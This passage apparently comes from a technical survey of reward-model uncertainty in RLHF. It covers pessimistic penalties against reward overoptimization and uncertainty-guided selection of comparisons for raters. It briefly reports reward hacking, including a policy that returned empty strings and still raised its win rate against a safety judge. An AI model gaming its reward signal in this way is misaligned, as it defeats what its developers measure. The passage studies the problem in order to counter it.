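The adversary in AdvPO has to use the same weights for every response. Suppose that half of the policy's responses have one unit more of some untested feature than the reference responses do, and the other half have one unit less. A per-response penalty would lower the reward of every response. In AdvPO the differences average to zero, so the penalty is zero, because an error in that feature's weight raises the estimated reward of half the responses exactly as much as it lowers that of the other half. AdvPO's penalty is the policy-level width from the pessimism proof of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao.

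Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalizing each response separately, and argue that it therefore improves the policy more effectively. Its advantage is that it does not penalize errors that cancel. Lower conservatism is not an advantage in itself, because lowering c would also make the penalty less conservative.

However, F adds up the features of individual responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between responses. The earlier pair of responses, with features (1,1) and (1,0), has the same first feature, so comparing them gives no information about that feature's weight. After 100 such comparisons, AdvPO's matrix still gives a width of about 0.1 for one unit of the first feature, as if the raters had tested it. If the policy's responses have more of this feature than the reference responses, the penalty is much too small.

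Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. They report that it outperformed standard PPO and existing uncertainty-based methods, including in a human-assisted evaluation.

Banerjee and Gopalan instead put the uncertainty into the KL penalty, using the variance across ten reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds reward uncertainty into policy optimization, estimating it either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

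How far these results can be trusted depends partly on how the researchers chose the coefficient. Coste and colleagues chose it using gold rewards. Yang and colleagues plotted gold scores for a range of coefficients, so the best curve can be identified only after seeing those scores. Zhai and colleagues report neither its value nor how they chose it. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed it at 1, and Ahmed and colleagues avoided an explicit coefficient by taking the minimum.

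### Separating uncertainty from averaging

Averaging several reward models can improve selection even if their disagreement is not used. Suppose, as before, that each score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the true reward and the noise each have variance 1. The winner's expected true reward is proportional to 1/√(1 + N), where N is the noise variance. Averaging five scores with independent noise reduces N from 1 to 0.2, which raises the winner's expected true reward by 29% for any n. A fair test of an uncertainty penalty therefore compares the penalized score with the unpenalized mean of the same ensemble.

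The next table uses win rates published by Coste and colleagues to compare how often each rule beat the single reward models when a quarter of the labels were flipped. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Method and reward-model size | Mean | Mean − 0.5u² |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
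| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounted for at least two thirds of the improvement at every reward-model size. In PPO, the penalty accounted for more than half, and for nearly all of it with the smallest reward models. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy into regions where one ensemble member is badly wrong, since one very high score can raise the mean a lot.

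Eisenstein and colleagues found much less benefit from the penalty. They published the judge's score for every value of β they tried in reinforcement learning, and the next table shows each method's best score across those values.

| Task and reward-model size | Single | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean − u | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
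| Summaries, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

Averaged over the six rows, the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble scores 0.24 higher than a single reward model, and the mean of a pretraining ensemble scores another 0.14 higher. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean changes the average score by −0.04 for fine-tuning ensembles and +0.02 for pretraining ensembles. These changes are small and the published scores have no error bars, so the penalty had no clear effect. Diversity helped mainly by improving the ensemble mean.

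Part of the disagreement with Coste and colleagues may come from the KL penalty. If each method uses its best β, a stronger KL penalty can prevent some of the damage that an uncertainty penalty would otherwise prevent. Flipped labels also make ensemble members disagree more, which gives an uncertainty penalty a stronger signal. Eisenstein and colleagues tested only c = 1, so another coefficient might have done better.

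The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from Zhai and colleagues, who trained policies on the same diverse ensemble with and without the penalty. On Reddit summaries, over four seeds, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward led to significant overoptimization, and subtracting the width from the mean eliminated it. The penalty also lowered the learned reward. Zhai and colleagues suggest the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad.

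### Larger models, merged models and stronger KL penalties

A developer who can afford five reward models could use the memory for one larger model instead. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results allow a rough comparison:

| Reward models | Total parameters | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million, mean | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
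| Five of 770 million, mean | 3.85 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

In three of the four comparisons in this table, a single larger model did better than an ensemble of separately pretrained members, even though it had fewer parameters in total. The judge is an even larger model of the same family, trained on the same preference comparisons, which may favor the larger reward models. Coste and colleagues argue that the gains from ensembling and from larger models add up, since their ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters. A developer who already uses the largest reward model available can therefore still gain from an ensemble.

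Weight averaging tests the role of disagreement in another way. WARM, a 2024 method from Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to produce one. For linear heads on the same features, this gives exactly the ensemble's mean score, because

((θ₁ + θ₂)/2)·φ = (θ₁·φ + θ₂·φ)/2.

Deeper networks are not linear in their weights, but the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be averaged without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe WARM (weight-averaged reward models) as outperforming traditional ensembles with less computation for scoring, and *UMM-RM* says weight averaging makes rewards more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging leaves a single model and no disagreement to measure, so its advantage can't come from an uncertainty penalty.

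A stronger KL penalty is also a serious alternative to an ensemble. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment with the smallest reward models, raising β from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the single model's score from −0.35 to 1.43. The best ensemble reached 1.75, so the stronger penalty achieved most of the improvement with a single model. But a developer doesn't know the best β in advance. At β = 0.025, the mean of the pretraining ensemble still scored 1.22, so the ensemble made a poor choice of β much less harmful.

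The experiments by Coste, Eisenstein, Zhai and their colleagues lack a useful control: shuffling the widths among responses to the same prompt, so that each response receives a penalty of realistic size that is unrelated to its own uncertainty. In best-of-n sampling, such a penalty adds noise to the selection. If the noise has the same variance as the scores, selecting from 12,500 responses becomes about as strong as selecting from 200 without noise. When the gold score peaks well before n = 12,500, this weaker selection alone could raise the gold score at n = 12,500. Researchers should therefore credit an improvement to uncertainty only if the uncertainty penalty does better than a shuffled one.

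For PPO, a better control would be a penalty that depends only on response length and distance from the reference model, fitted to match the ensemble's average width as closely as possible. If this penalty worked as well as the ensemble's, the ensemble would be a compute-intensive way to measure those two quantities. A constant penalty is not a useful control in either case because it doesn't change any rankings.

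### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some methods let an adversary choose the reward without computing a width at all. In 2024 a group led by Zhihan Liu showed that a familiar supervised loss can take the adversary's place. The adversary chooses a reward function r that makes the best policy look as poor as possible compared with some baseline responses, and it pays for fitting the human comparisons badly. It minimizes

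max_π {E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)} − E_base[r] + ξ·L(r),

where E_base averages over the baseline responses, L is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and ξ sets the price of a bad fit.

As in DPO, the reward equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + b(x), where π is the best policy for r and b(x) is the free constant. Substituting this into the maximum leaves only b(x), averaged over prompts. The baseline term subtracts the same b(x) again, and the objective becomes

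−β E_base[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + ξ·L(π).

Here L(π) is the DPO loss. Since π_ref is fixed, the first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. A developer can therefore get a form of pessimism by adding this loss to DPO, without a reward model or an ensemble. The argument requires conditions under which optimizing over the policy and the adversary in either order gives the same result. The method also still has a coefficient, ξ. A smaller ξ lets the adversary depart further from the data, which makes the method more cautious.

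*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the reward model but penalizes responses whose features are unusual for the initial policy. Let h be a response's feature vector, Δ the error in the reward weights, and V₀ the covariance matrix of the features under the initial policy. The error in the reward is Δ·h, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Δ·h ≥ −√(ΔᵀV₀Δ) · √(hᵀV₀⁻¹h).

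If the first square root is at most √B, subtracting √B times the second gives a cautious reward. The paper measures h from a reference vector so that the penalty grows with distance from typical responses. It uses this connection to explain why its regularizer reduces reward hacking.

This width has the same form as a last-layer Laplace width, but it is based on the initial policy's responses instead of the responses raters compared. Suppose the initial policy writes both formal and casual answers, and every comparison is between two answers in the same tone. The votes contain no information about which tone people prefer, but the penalty for changing tone is small because both tones are common, which makes V₀ large in the direction of tone. The method can discourage strange responses, as a KL penalty does, but it can't identify ordinary responses whose rewards the raters never tested.

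### Human judges and current models

Nearly all of these results come from automatic judges. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences but evaluated with reward models and PaLM 2. Among the experiments with uncertainty penalties above, only Zhang and colleagues report a human-assisted evaluation. Most of the policies had between 0.7 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024.

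Recent work has focused more on developing widths and formulas than on testing the resulting policies. No policy-training results have been published for *RewardUQ*, UARM or the entropic reward of Hahami and colleagues. The best-of-n test by Liu, Lu and Sun is an exception, but it too relied on a gold model.

The older results don't show what would happen with current reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization experiments, subtracting the standard deviation helped both kinds of ensemble at 220 million parameters, but it lowered the fine-tuning ensemble's score at 770 million and 3 billion. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the variance penalty still added about seven percentage points to the win rate at 1.3 billion parameters.

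## Experiments with uncertainty-guided exploration

A developer who can still ask raters for comparisons can use error bars to choose which two responses to show them. In most RLHF projects, the language model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks one, so chance determines the pair. The vote adds little if the responses are nearly identical or earlier votes have already settled which is better. Uncertainty-guided exploration has the language model write more than two responses per prompt and sends raters the pair whose comparison should be most useful.

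### Rules for choosing a pair

Suppose three ensemble members score four responses to a prompt:

| Member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean r | 1.7 | 1.3 | −2 | −2 |
| Width u | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

All three members rank A and B above C and D. They disagree about whether A or B is better, and disagree even more about C and D.

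The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the response with the highest r + c·u, which is A when c = 1. It needs a separate rule for choosing A's opponent, such as drawing a response at random. Double Thompson sampling draws a random ensemble member and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. In this example, it compares A with B. The maximum-variance rule, sometimes called infomax, picks the pair for which the members' predicted win probabilities vary most. These probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.73 for A beating B, and 0.12, 0.88 and 0.50 for C beating D, so the rule compares C with D.

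Whether that is a waste depends on who sees the responses. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider two cases: a deployed chatbot that asks its users to choose between two answers, and a project that pays annotators to choose. With a chatbot, each round's regret is the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two shown. If the means in the table are the true rewards, comparing A with B has a regret of 0.2, and comparing C with D has one of 3.7. Paid annotators can read poor responses without harm, so only the final model matters. With annotators, Liu and colleagues pick one response by Thompson sampling, then pick the opponent for which the predicted choice varies most. If the draw favors A, the opponent is B.

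The maximum-variance rule is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on human choices between short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They sampled many pairs of clips and asked people to compare those on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to the value of a question, and in their ablation it led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

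### What the proofs need from the width

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, give a guarantee for an upper-confidence-bound rule. They estimate the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen one. In each round, they pick the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper confidence limit and the highest lower one, then compare the response with the highest upper limit against a random opponent. After T rounds with d linear features, the final policy's loss on its worst prompt is of order d·log T/√T. The proof requires the confidence intervals to contain the true values for all prompts, responses and rounds at once, and the intervals' coefficient c grows roughly as √(2d·log T), which is about 270 for 4,096 features and 10,000 rounds.

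According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), double Thompson sampling has a no-regret guarantee, meaning that its average regret per round goes to zero, and the maximum-variance rule has a bound on the number of comparisons needed to find the best response. The guarantee for double Thompson sampling was proved for a fixed list of options and assumes draws from a suitable posterior. Liu and colleagues cite Qin, Wen and colleagues to justify using an ensemble in place of that posterior, but the cited result concerns linear rewards observed as numbers and requires far more ensemble members than anyone trains.

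The maximum-variance rule can work with less accurate error bars because it chooses comparisons only by their relative widths. Suppose the reward is linear in d features and the algorithm always compares the pair with the largest width u. Over T rounds, the widths of the compared pairs sum to about √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. Widths never grow as data accumulate, so the largest one at the end is at most the average, about √(d/T). If the error bars c·u are valid, the response with the highest estimated reward is then within about c·√(d/T) of the best. The algorithm never uses c, and dividing every width by 100 would ruin the intervals' coverage without changing which pairs it picks.

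This holds exactly when the rule ranks pairs by the variance of the reward difference. Most experiments instead rank them by the variance of the predicted probability, and the logistic function can change the order. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions give reward differences of 0.5 and −0.5 for a pair of poems, and 4.5 and 1.5 for a pair of legal answers. The predicted probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38 for the poems and 0.99 and 0.82 for the legal answers, so the rule picks the poems. If the spread around each average were three times as large, the probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.18 for the poems and nearly 1 and 0.18 for the legal answers, so the rule would pick the legal answers.

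A more serious failure occurs when every ensemble member makes the same mistake. If all of them overrate long answers by the same amount, their predictions of which answer will be preferred, a long one or a short one, hardly differ. The rule is then unlikely to select the pair for labeling, however wrong the prediction is, whereas random selection would eventually include it. Exploration therefore needs widths that are larger where the errors are larger, even if their coverage isn't correct.

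### Exploration with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing pairs of responses while keeping the language model fixed. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. The reward model was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features, and an ensemble of ten such networks provided the uncertainty estimates. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons from Anthropic. It drew its votes at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two votes on the same pair matched 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if three in four raters preferred the same response in a typical pair.

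Passive exploration compared two random responses. Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and picked responses with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where a small temperature τ favors high scores. The other two rules were maximum variance and double Thompson sampling. The reward model trained further after each round of 32 votes. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts and recorded how often the simulated rater would prefer that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

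Double Thompson sampling did best across five seeds. It needed about 3,000 votes to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Maximum variance did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier votes had already shown to be poor, like C and D in the example. The 100 candidates from a fixed model always include many such responses.

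The Boltzmann arm helps separate the benefit of the ensemble from the benefit of favoring high-scoring responses. Any rule that favors such responses has raters compare good answers of similar quality, which could reduce the number of votes needed even without an uncertainty estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried many rules based on a single reward model, including purely greedy ones, and found none better than Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature. Double Thompson sampling still needed far fewer votes than Boltzmann exploration, so much of its advantage comes from the ensemble.

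The size of the saving is less certain. All the win-rate curves flattened, and on a nearly flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in votes. Each reward model also trained only on its latest 3,200 votes, so by 30,000 votes the passive arm was using only about 11% of its data. It might have caught up sooner if it had used all of it. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead attribute the flattening to the reward models' limited capacity.

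They checked the ensemble's uncertainty with joint predictions. After 40,000 votes, its loss on single votes was about the same as a single reward model's, but its joint loss was much lower. They did not measure coverage. They also tuned the scale of the ensemble's outputs separately for each rule for best performance. This matters for Thompson sampling because the scale determines how often two members score different responses highest.

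### Learning online with Gemma

Two years later, much of the same team trained the language model too. Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated the raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, again trained on real human feedback. They compared four algorithms using 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one vote per prompt.

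| Algorithm | Responses come from | Pair shown to the rater | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial model | Two random responses | Once, after all the votes |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random responses | Retraining every 25,600 votes |
| Online | Current model | Random two of 16 | After every 64 votes |
| Information-directed | Current model | Maximum-variance pair of 16 | After every 64 votes |

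The last algorithm uses the reward model described earlier, with 100 pairs of random and trained heads on one backbone. A separate head makes the ordinary reward estimate, and only its errors train the backbone. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs among the 16 responses and picks the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the ensemble.

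The information-directed algorithm used fewer than 20,000 votes to match the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's, averaged over 1,000 unseen prompts.

This tenfold saving combines two changes. The offline algorithm collects votes only on what the initial model writes, so the reward model has little data on the better responses that training later produces. The online algorithm keeps collecting votes on the current model's responses, and this alone improved results a lot. The online algorithm also depended on an adjustment unrelated to uncertainty. Training normally pushes each response up or down by p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that it beats its opponent. If p is 0.7, the two pushes are +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small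 positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, the win rate eventually collapsed unless they lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier model, and both remedies gave worse results.

The difference in performance between the online and information-directed algorithms shows how much uncertainty contributes. Asghari and colleagues plot a clear further improvement and credit both changes with enormous gains, but they report the saving in votes only relative to offline training. The comparison between these two algorithms is fairly clean because they differ in how they choose pairs and in the shape of the reward head, and the researchers report that the new head did not help the other algorithms.

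However, the comparison doesn't show that the gain depends on the ensemble measuring uncertainty well. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." If 12 of 16 responses have the same meaning, a random pair will have no real difference 55% of the time. A rule that picked the two responses with the most different meanings would avoid these wasted pairs without an ensemble. Asghari and colleagues did not report testing such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain it would achieve.

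They also did not report coverage, and they describe no resampling or reweighting of votes. All 100 trainable networks apparently learn from the same labels, so the ensemble lacks the variance that randomized labels would add. This should do less harm here than in a pessimistic algorithm. In the linear analysis by Pearce and colleagues, an ensemble that randomizes only its priors shrinks the variance to a fraction q² of its prior value instead of the correct fraction q. If every direction starts with the same prior variance, squaring q does not change how the directions rank by variance.

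The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm, where n is the number of votes and a and b are constants. They then projected that a million votes with the information-directed algorithm would match a billion with offline training. The offline data end at 200,000 votes, so the projection extends 5,000 times beyond them. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 votes to a 1,000-fold saving at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both algorithms eventually win every comparison, although the win rates of Dwaracherla and colleagues leveled off.

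The choice of the maximum-variance rule is surprising because it did poorly in the earlier experiment. One likely explanation is that the candidates now come from a model that keeps improving. Once the model rarely writes very poor responses, the rule wastes fewer votes on them.

### Training the policy directly on the votes

Liu and colleagues measured the saving against a passive algorithm that also learns online. Their method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), trained Pythia language models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen transformer chose which pairs of responses to compare, and an existing reward model served as the rater, always selecting the response it scored higher. These selections trained both the ensemble and the policy, which learned through DPO or one of two similar methods.

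With DPO, SEA reached the same win rates as passive online learning with a half to a fifth of the votes. It also beat passive learning at all three model sizes and with all three training methods. If using uncertainty gave Asghari and colleagues a similar reduction, online learning would account for the remaining factor of two to five in their tenfold reduction. This estimate is rough because the models, tasks and raters differ.

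SEA also trains the policy on artificial votes from its own ensemble members, which require no human effort. In an ablation with the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing pairs actively improved on passive learning even without the artificial votes, and adding the votes improved results further. But SEA picks the response that one ensemble member scores highest from a set of candidates, while the passive method uses two random responses. SEA's winning responses are therefore likely to be better even if the ensemble's disagreement contains no useful information. A greedy arm like the Boltzmann one would show how much of the improvement comes from this difference.

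Liu and colleagues compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, and maximum variance gave the worst. But when they evaluated the trained policy, maximum variance beat double Thompson sampling, and a mixed rule, which pairs a response from Thompson sampling with an opponent chosen by variance, did best. This seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, but the two experiments used the votes differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues used them to train a reward model that picks the best of 100 responses. Such a model has to distinguish among good responses, and double Thompson sampling selects pairs of good responses. Liu and colleagues used the votes for DPO, where they point out that two similarly good responses give a weak training signal.

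Mehta and colleagues also adapted their rule to DPO. Their proof gets valid intervals from kernel regression, which isn't practical for a language model, so they used the variation between dropout masks instead and let the user set the coefficient. The guarantee therefore no longer applies. (Their printed formula for the standard deviation also fails to subtract the mean, so it would give a word with a log-probability of −5 under every mask a width of about 5 instead of zero.) They tested the method on eight combinations of model and dataset, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the rater. It generally beat random selection, especially later in training, but they describe the results as noisy, with high standard errors and few seeds.

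Active preference optimization, by Das and colleagues, replaces the Hessian with the covariance of feature differences and asks only about the most uncertain comparisons. Its guarantee assumes a linear reward, as *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone was less efficient than also favoring good responses. Melo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, combine epistemic uncertainty with entropy when selecting from a pool of existing pairs. In experiments on recorded human comparisons, they report needing fewer labels. A second criterion is useful when raters label many pairs at once, say 64, because the most uncertain pairs may all concern the same question.

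### Optimism without an explicit width

Some algorithms get optimism from the training loss and never compute an error bar. They reverse the adversary that Zhihan Liu's group used for pessimism, choosing a reward function that makes the best policy look good compared with the baseline responses. The reward function maximizes

max_π {E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)} − E_base[r] − ξ·L(r),

where ξ is again the price of fitting the votes badly, as measured by L. Substituting the DPO formula for the reward, as in the pessimistic case, turns this into

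−β E_base[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − ξ·L(π).

The first term rewards the policy for making the baseline responses less likely, which moves it toward responses that raters have not seen. The second term is the usual DPO objective.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM), proposed independently in 2024, both add an optimistic term to the DPO loss. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), from the same year, lets the developer choose the sign of the term, making the method optimistic when new votes are available and pessimistic when the dataset is fixed.

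A width is still present in these methods, at least in the linear case. Take a fixed policy whose average features differ from the baseline's by g, and approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic with curvature H around the fitted weights θ̂. The optimistic weights then maximize

θ·g − (ξ/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ̂ + H⁻¹g/ξ. The policy's estimated advantage rises by gᵀH⁻¹g/ξ = u(g)²/ξ, where u is the Laplace width without a prior, so the bonus is proportional to the variance. Like the penalty λu² with a fixed λ, a bonus with a fixed ξ becomes too small to cover the errors as data accumulate.

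These methods avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, but they don't provide a way to choose which of several responses to send to raters. Liu and colleagues tested XPO in the same online system as SEA. XPO did slightly better than passive learning with the 1-billion-parameter model and worse with the larger models. When GPT-4o-mini acted as the rater, XPO eventually overtook passive learning. SEA did better than XPO in both cases. Liu and colleagues did not test SELM or VPO.

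### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. The experiments trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with raters ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5. The method tested, active preference learning (APL), picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit reward.

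The results cover 27 combinations of task, rater and model, mostly averaged over three seeds. Random choice had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of them. With raters from the GPT-5 family, it won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Some of the other win rates are poor measures of response quality. In one run with a safety reward model as the judge, the policy learned to return an empty string to every sampled prompt, and its win rate still rose above 70%. On harmlessness, APL avoided some of the collapses that occurred with random choice, most clearly with Gemma-2B, but it had collapses of its own on general instructions.

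APL does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because high entropy means that the policy can write many different responses, not that the reward function is unknown. APL's second step favors pairs whose outcome the policy can predict. If the policy's implied rewards for two responses differ by 3, it predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the same response, and a vote provides about a fifth as much information about the reward difference as a vote on an evenly matched pair. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, they tested only this method. Liu and colleagues had already found that APL's advantage over passive learning disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters, while SEA's remained in the same setup.

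Yet Melikidze and colleagues got good results by choosing pairs with large predicted gaps. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models in 12 families and used an ensemble to choose a pair for an AI judge. One of their new rules pairs the top response under one posterior draw with the bottom response under another. The other takes the pair with the highest upper limit on the probability that one response beats the other. In the four-response example, both rules would compare A or B with C or D, even though all three ensemble members agree on the outcome. Averaged over four datasets, these rules beat random choice, double Thompson sampling and maximum variance. They needed as little as a sixth of the labels to match or exceed earlier ways of building datasets.

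The two studies differ in where the responses come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and much less on that of the rejected ones. With a pool of 30 models, a selection rule can greatly improve the preferred response by taking it from a stronger model. Selection can improve it less when one policy generates all the candidates, as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. One of the baselines that Melikidze and colleagues tested supports this explanation. It always treats the response of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than that of one with 0.6 billion, without using a rater. They found it effective for DPO but not for other uses of the data. A pair whose outcome is known in advance can train a policy to imitate the better response, but it provides almost no new information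 about the reward function.

| Study | Source of the responses | Basis for choosing pairs | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing summaries | Ensemble disagreement | No improvement |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from a fixed model | Thompson sampling, ten heads | About a tenth of the votes |
| Liu and colleagues | Current policy | Thompson sampling and variance | A half to a fifth of the votes |
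| Mehta and colleagues | Current policy | Upper bounds from dropout | Better, with high standard errors |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current policy | Variance across 100 members | Better, saving not stated |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Large gaps, with ensemble bounds | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Entropy and reward gap | No consistent improvement |

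Active selection worked best when it used disagreement within an ensemble and had many new responses to choose from. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble but chose from existing pairs of summaries, so they couldn't construct more informative comparisons. Their study is also the only one in the table that tested selection with human votes. The others used reward models or language models as raters. A reward model applies the same reward function to every pair, which may be easier for another neural network to learn than the judgments of many people.

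In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds per cycle with APL and 9 seconds with random choice. This difference is large when an AI judge labels the pairs almost instantly, but small compared with the time people would need to read and compare a batch of responses. With human raters, even a modest reduction in votes could therefore justify the extra computing time.
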